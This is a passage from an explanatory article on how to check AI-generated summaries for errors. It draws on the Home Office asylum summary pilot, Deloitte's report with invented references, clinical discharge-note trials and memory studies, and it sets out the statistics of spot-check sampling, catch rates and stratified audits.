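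In the pilot, specialists found 90 bad summaries in every 1,000 and removed them all. If the tool still has the same error rate but specialists check only 1% of its output, they would find about one of those 90, and the other 89 would go to caseworkers. The risk to claimants has therefore grown a great deal, even if the error rate has not changed.

### Seven reports in four months

Caseworkers can report a bad summary by writing to an inbox, which received seven reports in four months. This low number is weak evidence that the summaries are good. If the tool produced 20,000 summaries and only 9% were bad, there would have been 1,800 to report.

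Caseworkers may have missed most of the errors. They may also have noticed many but used the transcript instead and moved on, because writing to an inbox takes time and doesn't help with the current claim. Either explanation is consistent with the seven reports, though the second is much less worrying for claimants. Illingworth rightly says that the number is better evidence about the inbox than about the summaries.

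The department's regular quality check covers interviews and decisions, including whether the caseworker considered all the evidence, but it does not cover the AI summary. The Open Rights Group presumably means this when it says there is "no quality assurance" for the summaries, since the same list of findings mentions the specialists' checks. Monitoring can also lapse. In April, ministers told Parliament that specialists were still testing the companion policy tool, but by August, according to the Electronic Immigration Network, Norris's successor Anna Turley had confirmed that this testing was over.

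### The person who knows what the interview contained

Claimants are best placed to notice errors in a summary, because they were at the interview and lived through the events. They can correct the record of their interview, as Illingworth points out, but they can't see the summary. Before the rollout, the Home Office told Parliament that it gave claimants no details of its processes or tools, and that AI had not changed this. In August 2026, Turley confirmed that claimants "are not specifically told AI has been used".

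The pilot left open whether caseworkers always relied on the transcript. If they did, the Home Office could reasonably argue that claimants don't need to correct the summaries, because the summaries don't affect decisions. A legal opinion that the Open Rights Group commissioned in March 2026 concluded that the department could be breaking data protection law if it denies applicants the chance to correct inaccurate summaries. No court appears to have ruled on this.

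If the department showed claimants their summaries, many would need a translation and help from a lawyer, and some would want to argue about emphasis. But it could start with a few hundred claimants and ask them what was missing, which would test for omissions in a way that its own specialists can't.

Outside experts can't do much checking either. The Home Office refused a request for information about how it evaluated the pilots, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates freedom of information in the UK, upheld the refusal in June 2026. The ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) accepted that exemptions for policy-making and for information given in confidence applied. The ruling doesn't show whether the evaluation was sound. The Home Office hasn't published the instructions it gives the model, and it has no plans for an independent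 audit because, it says, the tools are still at an early stage. Neither tool is on the government's public register of algorithms, though the department says it is completing the records retrospectively.

The Open Rights Group also questions whether the tools have made the system faster. Average monthly initial decisions since April 2026 were about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and the average time from interview to decision was 29% longer. These figures are weak evidence against the summaries, because staffing and government priorities affect the totals far more than saving 23 minutes a case could. Even before the rollout, the department was losing decision-makers at a rate of 42% a year. The totals do show that saving time in a pilot does not guarantee quicker decisions.

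### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

Unlike asylum summaries, published reports can be read by anyone, including people who know the subject better than the authors or the client. In July 2025, Australia's employment department published a 237-page report by the consulting firm Deloitte on the computer system that applies penalties to people on unemployment benefits. The department had paid about 440,000 Australian dollars for the report. A corrected version, dated September 2025, removed an invented quotation from a court judgment and references to academic works that did not exist. In it, Deloitte also disclosed that it had used a GPT-4o tool.

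Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, raised the alarm. He first noticed a reference to a book by Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university, the Associated Press reported that October. He had never heard of the book, and its title did not fit her field. He then found up to 20 errors, and considered the false account of the court case the most serious because the government might rely on it.

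Anyone with a library catalogue could have discovered that the book did not exist, without special access or any knowledge of the department's data. Rudge had a reason to check because he knew Crawford's work and the reference surprised him. To most readers, including the officials who accepted the report, it would have looked like an ordinary footnote. The mistake about the court case took more effort to confirm, since a checker had to read the judgment. But once Rudge had found one invented reference, he had good reason to distrust the rest.

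Deloitte confirmed that some footnotes and references were wrong and agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. It said it had resolved the matter with the client but did not say whether AI had caused the errors. The department said that the substance of the report and its recommendations had not changed. That could be true, because a statement can be correct even if its reference is wrong, but readers cannot use wrong references to check what the report says about the law.

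This case doesn't show how often consultants' reports contain such errors, since it became public only because a specialist happened to read the report. The error was also easy to prove, because the report cited a book that doesn't exist. If the report had instead left out the most important part of a judgment, its footnotes would still have been accurate. Rudge might have noticed the omission anyway, because he knew the law. Nobody like him will come across a faulty asylum summary by chance, because only the Home Office can read those summaries.

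## What do domain experts catch, and what do they still miss?

People who know a subject and its records usually catch some kinds of error in AI summaries but rarely catch others. In one recent hospital trial, doctors removed most of the claims a model had invented but left most of its misreadings of medical abbreviations in place.

### Discharge notes in a children's emergency department

When a hospital sends a patient home, a doctor signs a discharge summary that describes what happened and what should happen next. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial of AI drafts at a paediatric emergency department. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children to have their documents prepared with or without an AI draft, and the analysis included 117 cases. In 59 of them, staff assembled the documents from standard templates. In the other 58, a model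 running on the hospital's own computers wrote a draft, which clinicians could edit before signing.

The clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts, so most of them were doing more than adding a signature. How well they did depended on the kind of error:

| Error in the AI draft | Number | Corrected | Left in the signed document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | 22 | 18 (82%) | 4 |
| Abbreviation expanded wrongly | 22 | 6 (27%) | 16 |

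The numbers are small, but a gap this wide would rarely arise by chance (p < 0.001 on Fisher's exact test). The test treats the errors as independent, so the evidence would be weaker if one doctor overlooked the same wrong expansion in six drafts.

The model made the two kinds of error equally often, but neither the edits nor the signed documents show this on their own. Unsupported additions accounted for 18 of the 24 corrections, so a manager who looked only at the edits would think additions were the model's main weakness. The signed documents would suggest that abbreviations were, since they accounted for 16 of the 20 remaining errors. Yesil rightly says that a hospital has to compare the unedited drafts with the final records to learn what its reviewers miss.

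Nobody rated any discrepancy in the 117 final records as seriously consequential. That is reassuring, but with 58 AI-assisted cases, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 5%. Families understood the visit about equally well with either kind of document. The trial took place in one department and did not follow the children's health after discharge.

### Why doctors notice an addition but not an expansion

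The most likely explanation is that doctors compare a draft with what they remember of the visit. Suppose a doctor examines a child with a cough and writes "Chest NAD [nothing abnormal detected]. No tests." If the draft adds "The chest X-ray was clear," the doctor remembers that there was no X-ray and deletes the sentence.

Suppose the draft expands "NAD" to "no acute distress" when the doctor meant "no abnormality detected". Both are standard meanings. The doctor remembers finding nothing worrying and expects a reassuring phrase, so the draft seems right. But the two phrases mean different things to the next doctor, because a child can look comfortable and still have an abnormal chest.

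People who know what they meant tend to read that instead of what is on the page, which is also why writers overlook their own typing errors. The doctor who wrote the notes may therefore be poor at catching misread shorthand, though they may be the best person to catch an invented X-ray. A colleague might question "no acute distress" but could not know the X-ray was invented without opening the record.

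Doctors may have noticed some of the 16 uncorrected expansions and chosen to leave them. Deleting a false sentence takes a second, but a doctor at the end of a shift might judge a clumsy expansion harmless and not fix it.

Hospitals have a good reason to expand abbreviations, which often limit how well patients understand their records (Grossman Liu, Russell and colleagues, 2022, *Effect of Expansion of Abbreviations and Acronyms on Patient Comprehension*). But patients are also the readers least able to tell when an expansion is wrong. A simple safeguard would be to keep each abbreviation beside its expansion, as in "no acute distress (NAD)", and to show the doctor a short list of every expansion in the draft. The doctor would then check the words themselves instead of the general impression they give.

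### What clinicians find when they check every sentence

Clinicians who label errors for a study give a better idea of how many errors there are than doctors signing discharge summaries, who have other patients waiting. The clinicians in a study have more time and know that their task is to find errors.

The 1.47% rate of unsupported sentences that Williams cites comes from Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. Clinicians labelled each sentence of the AI-written notes by type of error and separately judged how much harm an error could do. They also found an omission rate of 3.45%, more than twice the rate for unsupported sentences. All seven authors list an affiliation with Tortus AI, a London company that makes this kind of software, and they developed the method partly to compare versions of their own system.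 The company benefits if the rates look low, though that doesn't make the figures wrong.

Both rates are more likely to be too low than too high, because annotators can count only the errors they notice. If these clinicians noticed two thirds of the unsupported sentences, the true rate would be 2.2% instead of 1.47%. Labelling the sentences in a note also can't reveal what the note left out. To find omissions, a clinician has to start from the consultation and decide which details the note needed.

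Kornblith and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, reviewed summaries of 100 randomly chosen adult emergency visits in San Francisco. Of GPT-4's summaries, 10% contained inaccurate information, 42% contained unsupported additions and 47% left out something clinically relevant. Only a third had no errors. These rates look far worse than Asgari and colleagues', partly because they are per summary rather than per sentence. GPT-4 is also long out of date.

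Inaccuracies and unsupported additions were most common in the plan, the part of the summary that says what should happen next. Omissions were concentrated in the patient's account of the problem and the findings of the physical examination. A doctor with five minutes could therefore compare every item in the plan with the record, then read the original history and examination notes for anything the summary left out. Most of the errors were minor, with an average harm score of 0.57 out of 7. Only three scored 4 or more, the level at which permanent harm becomes possible.

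None of this shows how many omissions a doctor would notice while signing a draft, and Yesil gives no figure for omissions in the paediatric trial. Results from another study hint that editing does not fix omissions. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, six emergency physicians in South Korea wrote discharge notes for 50 test cases, with and without AI drafts. According to JUCM, a journal of urgent care medicine, the notes they wrote alone scored 4.03 out of 5 for completeness, the notes they edited from AI drafts scored 4.23, and the unedited drafts scored 4.34.

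The doctors did better with the drafts than without them, but their edits made the drafts slightly less complete. They may have cut details they reasonably thought unnecessary. Still, completeness would probably have risen if they had been finding and filling important gaps. epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026), which reviews a study of 384 hospital discharges, also identifies missing details as the main remaining concern.

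### Different checkers find different errors

Careful readers miss errors even when the whole source fits on a page or two. Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024), in *STORYSUMM*, took 32 amateur short stories from Reddit and had three models summarise each one, which gave them 96 summaries of about a paragraph each. Three groups of people then looked for statements that misrepresented the story or had no support in it:

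- Three freelancers marked each sentence as faithful or unfaithful. A summary counted as unfaithful if at least two of them objected to the same sentence.
- Three of the paper's authors, who had experience in this kind of research, judged each summary as a whole and discussed their disagreements until they settled on an answer.
- Three other freelancers judged each summary after reading a list of possible errors suggested by GPT-4.

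The researchers reviewed the third group's findings by hand, removed the false alarms, and then merged the results. They ended up with 60 unfaithful summaries and 36 faithful ones.

| Checkers | Unfaithful summaries found, out of 60 | Faithful summaries wrongly rejected, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Freelancers, sentence by sentence | 35 | 0 |
| Experts, after discussion | 43 | 0 |
| Freelancers with GPT-4's suggestions | 50 | 15 |

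The two zeros mean little, because the researchers accepted every error that the first two groups reported. The small overlap between the groups is more important. Only 20 of the 60 unfaithful summaries were found by all three groups, and each group found some that both of the others missed.

The errors that every group found tended to concern the main events of a story. Those that some groups missed were often in small details or subtle changes of meaning. In one story, a man turns down the main character and his husband then insults her, but the summary had the same man do both. Only the group with GPT-4's suggestions noticed. In another, the narrator seems to be looking for love on Valentine's Day but is really luring a woman to her death so that he can eat her heart. The summary presented him as dreaming of finding love, and the freelancers who worked sentence by sentence did not flag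 it. The story's opening gave plenty of support for that sentence on its own.

The experts spent about ten hours on the task. Before their discussion, all three agreed on only 46% of the summaries, whereas three people tossing coins would all agree on 25%. A company that has only one expert check its summaries won't see this disagreement and may assume that expert's verdict is correct.

The choice of checkers made an even larger difference than the method. In an earlier round, four workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, voted on each summary, and 97% passed as faithful. With four freelancers from Upwork, 64% passed. Only 37.5% of the summaries turned out to be faithful, so the Mechanical Turk workers had missed nearly all of the unfaithful ones.

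Comparing two groups also gives a rough estimate of what both missed. The experts found 43 unfaithful summaries, including 24 of the 35 that the first freelancers had found. If the experts caught the same share of all the unfaithful summaries, there were about 63 in total (43 × 35 ÷ 24). The two groups together found 54, which leaves about nine, and the third group found six more. The estimate assumes that the summaries one group missed were no harder than usual for the other to catch. Subtle errors are hard for everybody, so the true total is probably higher. Any team can make the same calculation if two people check the same summaries without seeing each other's answers.

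An error count from one group of checkers is therefore usually an underestimate. For example, Home Office specialists rejected 9% of the asylum summaries in the pilot, but that figure includes only the summaries in which they noticed a problem.

The *STORYSUMM* results also weakly suggest that errors become harder to see as models improve. Among the unfaithful summaries that the first freelancers found, all three freelancers spotted the same error in 9 of the 15 by older models but only 5 of the 20 by newer ones. Subbiah and colleagues expect this trend to continue. However, chance could explain the difference (p = 0.08), and the two sets of models summarised different stories.

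Amateur fiction is an unusually hard test because it is full of twists and ambiguity. Experts checking a plain factual report would probably miss fewer errors per page, but they would often have far more pages to read.

### What it means when doctors approve a summary

Imperial College London describes a much larger study, covering 1,294 real hospital stays, in which GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, drafted discharge summaries from patients' electronic records. Twelve doctors who routinely write such summaries judged an AI summary for half of the stays and the clinician's original for the other half, without knowing which were which. They approved 92% of the AI summaries with only minor changes, compared with 70% of the clinicians' summaries. They also rated the AI summaries as more accurate and complete, and less likely to contain potentially harmful errors or gaps.

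This is good evidence that doctors find the AI summaries more acceptable. Its value as evidence of accuracy depends on whether the twelve doctors could open the patients' records, which Imperial's account of the study doesn't specify.

An experienced doctor can find many problems in a discharge summary without seeing the patient's records, such as a missing follow-up plan or a drug that makes no sense for the diagnosis. Domain experts can spot some omissions because they know what a summary ought to contain. But if a patient's potassium was 2.9, which is too low, and the summary gives it as 3.9, which is normal, a doctor who sees only the summary has no reason to object. If the assessors worked without the records, their accuracy ratings measured how plausible the summaries seemed to well-informed readers.

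If the doctors had the records, the result is much stronger, although it would still depend on how much of each record they read. The researchers could test how much the records matter by having the doctors judge each summary twice, first without the record and then with it open, and counting how many approvals the doctors withdrew.

The assessors wanted more than minor changes to 30% of the clinicians' summaries, which doctors write under time pressure from information scattered across several systems. A hospital deciding whether to use AI drafts should compare them with the summaries its doctors actually write, not with what a careful specialist could write in an hour. Imperial also says that the AI summaries sometimes contained incorrect information, and that a clinician must review each one.

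### When the tool has read only part of the record

A checker who opens the patient's record can still miss errors if they read only the notes that the tool used. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports on a record-summarising tool at a group of seven hospitals. The tool was made by Epic, which also makes a widely used records system. It produced 706 summaries, using an average of 5.8% of each patient's available notes.

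That may be reasonable, since hospital notes are repetitive and the latest ones often matter most. But a doctor who compares such a summary with the notes behind it could find every statement supported and learn nothing about the other 94%. When the researchers had the tool write the same summary again, only 38% of 385 pairs of summaries had the same meaning. Two doctors who asked for a summary of the same patient could start with different understandings of the case.

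The headline figure comes from an automatic detector, which flagged 11.79% of 40,452 separate claims as unsupported. Yesil Science calls these claims fabricated, which overstates the result. The researchers compared the detector with physicians on only five summaries, which contained 295 claims. Its labels matched the physicians' on 97% of them. If the other 3% were all false alarms, and the same rate held in the full set, about a quarter of the flagged claims would be supported.

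Of the clinicians surveyed, 98% found the tool easy to use, and 46% were comfortable relying on it with little checking. Even if a quarter of the flags were false, about one claim in twelve would still be unsupported, so the other clinicians had good reason to be more cautious.

### When a summary changes what the expert remembers

The doctors in the paediatric trial probably removed so many invented claims because they remembered the visits. Reading a wrong summary may make that memory less reliable as a check.

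Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, showed people a short animated video of a red car that approaches a junction, turns and hits a pedestrian. Some saw a stop sign at the junction and others a yield sign. Between 24 and 48 hours later, they read a summary of the video. The researchers had edited some of the summaries to name the wrong sign. Everyone then answered 12 two-choice questions about what they had seen.

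Of the people who had read an accurate summary, 83.6% chose the right sign. Only 44.8% did after a misleading one, which is slightly worse than guessing. The experiment included 328 people after attention checks, and the researchers put the probability of such a gap arising by chance below one in a thousand. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) points out that people generally remembered the video, since 96.6% correctly recalled whether it was day or night.

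The gap is 38.8 percentage points, so for roughly 39 people in every 100, the answer depended on which summary they had read. This does not prove that their memories changed, since some may never have noticed the sign and simply repeated what they read in the summary. The distinction hardly matters for a doctor signing a draft, because the error stays in the draft either way.

*Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (Neuroscience News, 2026) reports that warning people that an AI wrote the summary did not help. They were misled about equally often whether they thought the author was an AI or a person, and those who trusted AI less, or knew more about it, did no better.

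The result fits a long line of research. In a similar experiment in 1978, Elizabeth Loftus and colleagues showed people slides of an accident and found that misleading information caused more memory errors when people received it just before the memory test than straight after the slides. Doctors who read an AI draft immediately before signing it likewise receive any misleading information just before their memory is tested.

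Not every experiment has found such a large effect. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* describes one in which people who talked to a misleading chatbot had the most false memories. Those who only read a misleading summary had slightly more false memories than people who got honest information or none, but the difference could have been due to chance. With 36 people in each condition, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

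Sim and colleagues tested ordinary people on a detail of a cartoon accident, not doctors on their own patients. A doctor who spent an hour on a diagnosis will probably remember it better than a viewer remembers a road sign. The danger is greater for incidental details, such as which knee hurt or whether a symptom began on Monday or Tuesday. The experiment also tested a changed detail rather than an omission, and omissions may well be more common. When Sim and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite for 20 summaries of the videos, 19 did not mention that the car hit anyone.

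Experts who were present at the events are safer checking the draft against the record instead of their memory, or writing down the main facts before they open it. A doctor might note "left knee, since Tuesday, no X-ray" in ten seconds. If the draft then gives "right knee," the doctor can catch the error from the note, even if they now misremember which knee it was.

Many experts read the summary before the source, so they have no earlier memory of the events for it to distort. Caseworkers often use asylum summaries this way. Sim and colleagues did not test this order, so their result does not show whether reading the summary first helps or hurts.

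People are also poor judges of how much a summary has influenced them. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants read AI summaries alongside user reviews. Most were sceptical of the summaries and said they gave more weight to the reviews. Yet the summaries were more influential than the reviews about twice as often as participants ranked them so, and they often influenced people who had marked them as unhelpful. The caseworkers who told the Home Office that summaries had not affected their decisions may also have underestimated the influence.

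To judge a summary, an expert should read the source first, list what a correct summary would contain, and only then read the summary. The expert can then find omissions by comparing the summary with the list. Nobody could do this for every patient on a busy ward, but it is practical for a small sample.

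## How should a spot-check be drawn, and how much does it prove?

Comparing ten of a tool's summaries with their sources can expose a very bad tool, but it can't reliably distinguish a good tool from one that gets 5% of its summaries wrong. At that error rate, even a checker who never misses an error will find none in a random sample of ten 60% of the time.

### What a clean sample proves

Let *p* be the share of summaries that are wrong and *n* the number that someone picks at random and checks. Each pick is correct with probability 1 − *p*, so all *n* are correct with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This gives:

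chance of finding at least one error = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

When *p* is 5%, ten checks find an error 40% of the time. It takes 59 checks to raise that to 95%.

The formula also shows how high a tool's error rate could be when a sample contains no errors. After *n* clean checks, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/*n*, because at that rate a clean sample would turn up only one time in 20. The bound is about 5% after 60 clean checks and 1% after 300. The shortcut slightly overstates the bound for very small samples. After ten clean checks, it gives 30%, while the exact bound is 26%.

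Financial auditors use the same arithmetic. *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the PCAOB, the US body that oversees company auditors, gives an example in which an auditor will tolerate a failure rate of up to 5% in a company procedure. If a sample of 60 items contains no failures, the auditor may accept the procedure. Two failures may be too many, even though 2 in 60 is only 3.3%, because the true rate could easily be above 5%.

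The number of summaries a tool has produced has little effect on how many need to be checked. AUASB's *Auditing Standard ASA 530 Audit Sampling* (2021), the Australian version of the international standard, describes the effect of population size on sample size as negligible for large populations. Checking 60 summaries at random proves about as much about a set of 100,000 as about a set of 2,000.

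A spot-check that finds no errors is evidence only about the group from which the sample was drawn. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) describes a system that collects facts about plants and animals from written sources. Its first author checked 50 of the extracted facts and accepted them all, though the error rate could still be as high as 6%. All 50 came from facts in which the model had expressed high confidence, so the result doesn't show how accurate the others are. A second audit covered 50 high-confidence and 50 medium-confidence facts, and the quotation for each fact supported it. Neither audit could detect facts that the model had failed to extract.

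### When the checker misses errors

The arithmetic so far assumes that the checker notices every error in the sample. If the checker catches only a fraction *s* of errors, the chance that a random pick leads to a discovered error is *p* × *s*, so *ps* replaces *p* in the formula. The discharge-note trial in the children's emergency department gives realistic values for *s* of 82% (18/22) for unsupported additions and 27% (6/22) for wrongly expanded abbreviations.

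| Share of summaries that are wrong | Checks needed if the checker catches everything | Catch rate of 18/22 | Catch rate of 6/22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 36 | 109 |
| 5% | 59 | 72 | 219 |
| 1% | 299 | 365 | 1,097 |

The table gives the number of checks needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one error. The upper bound after a clean sample also changes, to about 3/(*ns*), where *n* is the number of summaries checked and *s* is the share of errors the checker catches. If a checker who catches 6 errors in 22 finds nothing wrong in 59 summaries, up to 18% of the tool's summaries could still be wrong.

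The engineer's catch rate for the re-imported billing tickets was zero, so *ps* is also zero and no number of checks by that engineer would find the error. Auditors call this nonsampling risk, and the PCAOB warns that someone who fails to recognise an error would miss it even after examining every item. A team should therefore consider who is checking before deciding how many items to check.

### Correcting an observed error rate

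*Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), by Rogan and Gladen, shows that the share of people who test positive for a disease is a bad estimate of the share who have it, and explains how to correct the estimate. Likewise, the share of summaries that a checker marks wrong in a spot-check is a bad estimate of the share that are wrong, and the same correction applies.

A checker rejects some wrong summaries and, by mistake, some correct ones. If *f* is the share of correct summaries that the checker wrongly rejects, the observed error rate is *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*. Solving for *p* gives the Rogan–Gladen formula:

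true error rate = (observed rate − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*)

If checkers never flag a correct summary, the true error rate is the share of summaries they flag divided by the share of wrong summaries they catch. If they flag 2% of summaries and catch 6 out of every 22 wrong ones, about 7% of the summaries are wrong.

False alarms matter a lot when errors are rare. If the checker wrongly rejects 1% of correct summaries, the same observed 2% implies a true rate of 3.8%. If the checker wrongly rejects 2%, there may be no real errors. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), experts reviewed a sample of the passages that paid online workers had marked as errors, and slightly over half contained none. The researchers suspect that workers who couldn't quickly find a statement in a long source marked it as wrong. Catching false alarms takes little extra work, because a second person has to re-read only the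 summaries that the first one rejected.

The corrected rate is also much less certain than it looks. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that allows for chance in both the spot-check and the measurement of the checker. The method was written for LLM judges, but the mathematics is the same for people. Suppose a checker rejects 10 of 500 summaries, and in earlier tests the same checker caught 6 of 22 errors and wrongly rejected none of 100 correct summaries. The interval for the true error rate runs from 0% to 14%.

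The range includes zero because a false-alarm rate of 2% would explain all ten rejections, and finding no false alarms in 100 correct summaries can't rule that rate out. If a second person confirms that the ten errors are real, the main remaining uncertainty is the catch rate. Based on a test with 22 errors, the catch rate could be from about 13% to 48%, so an observed error rate of 2% could mean a true rate of 4% to 15%. Allowing for chance in which summaries were drawn would widen that range.

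The interval's width depends heavily on *s* − *f*, because the formula divides by it. When *s* − *f* is 6/22, the correction multiplies every chance fluctuation in the observed rate by nearly four. Fiedler (2026) argues in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that when this difference is small, people should treat all the estimates with more caution instead of looking for a better formula.

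Fiedler also warns against measuring a checker on one model's output and reusing the result for another's. Suppose 5% of tool A's summaries and 6.7% of tool B's contain errors, and checkers never reject a correct summary. If A's errors are obvious and the checkers catch 80% of them, while B's read well and they catch 30%, they will reject 4% of A's summaries and about 2% of B's. A team that applied a single catch rate to both tools would choose B, which has the higher error rate.

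### An interval for 45 failures in 203

The Home Office's specialists failed 45 of the 203 asylum summaries they checked, or 22%. For a random sample of that size, the standard error is √(0.22 × 0.78 ÷ 203), or about 2.9 percentage points, and a 95% interval extends about twice that far in each direction. The more accurate Wilson method gives an interval of 17% to 28%.

That interval assumes every summary was equally likely to be sampled. If the specialists favoured difficult interviews, the rate for all summaries could be below 17%, and checking more interviews of the same kind would not fix this. The interval also assumes every verdict was correct. If the specialists noticed only two thirds of the bad summaries and rejected no good ones, the true rate would be about 33%. Finally, it counts the 19 summaries with unknown verdicts as passes.

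Checking 203 summaries at random would give a respectable estimate, and the confidence interval would be almost the same for 20,000 summaries as for 70,000. The low share of summaries checked, which the Open Rights Group criticises, does not weaken the estimate, but it leaves most bad summaries in use.

### Errors that come in groups

Suppose a company uses an AI tool to summarize 10,000 customer interviews, 200 of which took place through an interpreter. The tool confuses the interpreter's remarks with the customer's, so it gets all 200 of those summaries wrong and the rest right. The overall error rate is 2%, which many managers would accept.

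A random sample of 50 has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of including none of the interpreted interviews and a 37% chance of including exactly one, which looks like a fluke. These chances would be the same if the 200 errors were scattered among all the interviews, but the harm would be different. Here the tool misrepresents every customer who needed an interpreter, which even a precise estimate of the 2% error rate would not reveal.

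Such patterns are likely, since whatever causes a model to misread one document often causes it to misread others like it. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), 12 of 40 answers to questions about a set of documents contained an invented claim, and such claims tended to occur together, which the researchers took as a sign of systematic causes. The sample is small and the tools are old, but the errors with billing complaints in long reviews and with abbreviations would cluster for the same reason.

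Grouped errors do more damage to a spot-check when the checker also picks summaries in batches, such as everything from one Tuesday. The AUASB advises against drawing conclusions about a whole population from such blocks, because neighbouring items tend to resemble each other. A standard formula shows the cost:

effective sample size = *n* ÷ (1 + (*b* − 1) × *r*)

Here *b* is the number of summaries in each batch, and *r* is how strongly errors cluster within a batch, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (each batch is all right or all wrong). If a team checks 20 summaries from each of ten interviewers and *r* is 0.2, its 200 checks give about as much information as 42 independent ones. The confidence interval has to reflect this. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares reviews of 82 scientific papers, does this by redrawing whole papers at random, with all their reviews,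 and measuring how much the result varies.

### Sampling by group and by risk

In the interpreter example, a team that checked five of the 200 interpreted interviews would find five errors. If only half of the summaries were wrong, five checks would find at least one error 97% of the time. In stratified sampling, auditors divide the items into groups whose members are alike in some relevant way, then draw a random sample from each group.

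Choosing the groups takes knowledge of the data. An engineer might divide the records by length or file type, while someone who works with the records might know that one office writes its notes in shorthand, or that the categories changed in March. That person may have time to check only a few summaries, but ten minutes of their advice on where to look could be more useful than another hundred random checks.

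A team that samples groups at different rates has to weight the results by group size. Suppose it checks the summaries of 50 of 800 short documents and 50 of 200 long ones, and finds 1 wrong summary among the short documents (2%) and 15 among the long ones (30%). The unweighted error rate is 16%. Applying each group's rate to all its documents gives an estimated 16 wrong summaries of short documents and 60 of long ones, so the overall rate is 76 in 1,000, or 7.6%.

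In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026), a reviewer checked 103 of 4,879 documents, 78 short and only 25 long, although most of the full set was long. Because the researchers had fixed the chance of selection in advance, they knew that each short document in the sample represented about 26 others like it and each long one about 140.

How to divide the checks depends on what the team wants to know. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) grouped GPT-5.5's answers to a test by how confident the model was and estimated its overall accuracy from 200 human-checked answers. The estimate was typically off by 4.56 percentage points when each group got the same number of checks, and by 2.46 when larger groups got proportionally more. Matching that precision with equal numbers would take more than three times as many checks. But proportional sampling would give the interpreted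 interviews only one check in 50, so a team worried about small groups should set a minimum for each and accept a less precise overall figure.

Some items should always be checked rather than left to chance. The PCAOB tells auditors to examine every item where the risk of relying on a sample isn't justified, and to keep those items separate from the sample. In a hospital, that might mean checking every summary that changes the dose of a dangerous drug.

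A team can also look where errors seem likely, such as in very long documents or summaries that users complained about. This is the best way to find rare errors, but it works only for kinds of error that someone already suspects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes auditing whether people still understand AI-produced research. It recommends choosing some of the work at random, so that trends are meaningful, and relying more on warning signs when failures are rare. The same mix suits summaries, as long as the team calculates its error rate only from the random sample.

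### List what matters before reading the summary

Before opening the summary, the expert should read the source and list what a good summary must contain, then check the summary against that list for omissions. The list takes a minute or two to write. For an interview, it might be "uses it daily, cancelling in June, bank connection broken".

A reasonable objection comes from Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who have taught more than 5,000 engineers and product managers to test AI products. In their guide *AI Evals*, they advise against writing detailed marking criteria before reading examples, because reviewers can focus so much on the criteria that they overlook everything else. People's standards also change as they read. *How to Process Documents at Scale with LLMs* (2025), based on a talk by Shankar, describes people judging a tool that picks out names from tweets. They started with a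 rule that the tool should ignore hashtags, but after repeatedly seeing #ColinKaepernick, the name of a famous American football player, they decided that notable names should count.

The two pieces of advice are compatible because the list covers only what one interview contains, not what makes a good summary in general, and the expert can still read the summary freely after ticking off the list. But if the standard changes halfway through, the expert has to mark the earlier summaries again so that the error rate doesn't mix two standards.

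### Check in both directions

Tracing each statement in a summary back to the source exposes unsupported additions, but finding omissions requires starting from the source and checking what the summary left out. Auditors face the same problem when they look for unrecorded sales. Sampling the recorded sales can't reveal the missing ones, so the PCAOB suggests starting with shipping documents. ACCA, a professional body for accountants, gives the same advice for any test of whether records are complete.

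In *Empirical Analysis and Detection of Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Bug Report Summaries* (2026), even a detector trained on bug report summaries was worse at spotting removed information than added text.

When a report covers thousands of records, checking it from the source means drawing source records at random, including ones the report never mentions. *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (2026), a survey of AI benchmarks, used an automated process to select research papers. Its author then reviewed samples of the discarded and kept papers, and found one discarded paper that belonged in the survey. The author rightly did not take this as proof that omissions were negligible, because the samples covered only a small part of the largest pool. If a pipeline discards 9,000 records and a random sample of 200 includes one that should have been kept, the best estimate is 45 wrongly discarded records,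 but about 250 would also be consistent with the result.

A summary should normally count as a failure if the checker can't find its source. Otherwise, a tool would score better on a company's worst-kept records. Both auditing standards have a similar rule.

### Have two experts mark some of the same summaries

*AI Evals* recommends that most small and medium-sized companies put one expert in charge of quality, because committees argue and slow down. This is sensible for deciding what counts as an error, but when only one expert checks the summaries, there is no record of the errors that expert misses. A second expert should therefore check some of the same summaries without seeing the first expert's verdicts.

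The overlap between the errors two experts find can be used to estimate the total number of errors, as it was for the short-story summaries, and each expert's catch rate. If the first expert finds 8 errors, the second finds 6, and 4 are the same, the first expert's estimated catch rate is 67% (4 of the second's 6) and the second's is 50% (4 of the first's 8). Both estimates are probably too high, because both experts tend to miss the subtlest errors.

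The experts should discuss their disagreements only after both have finished. *AI Evals* suggests asking which rule would have settled each disagreement, adding that rule to the instructions, and marking the affected summaries again.

### Plant known errors

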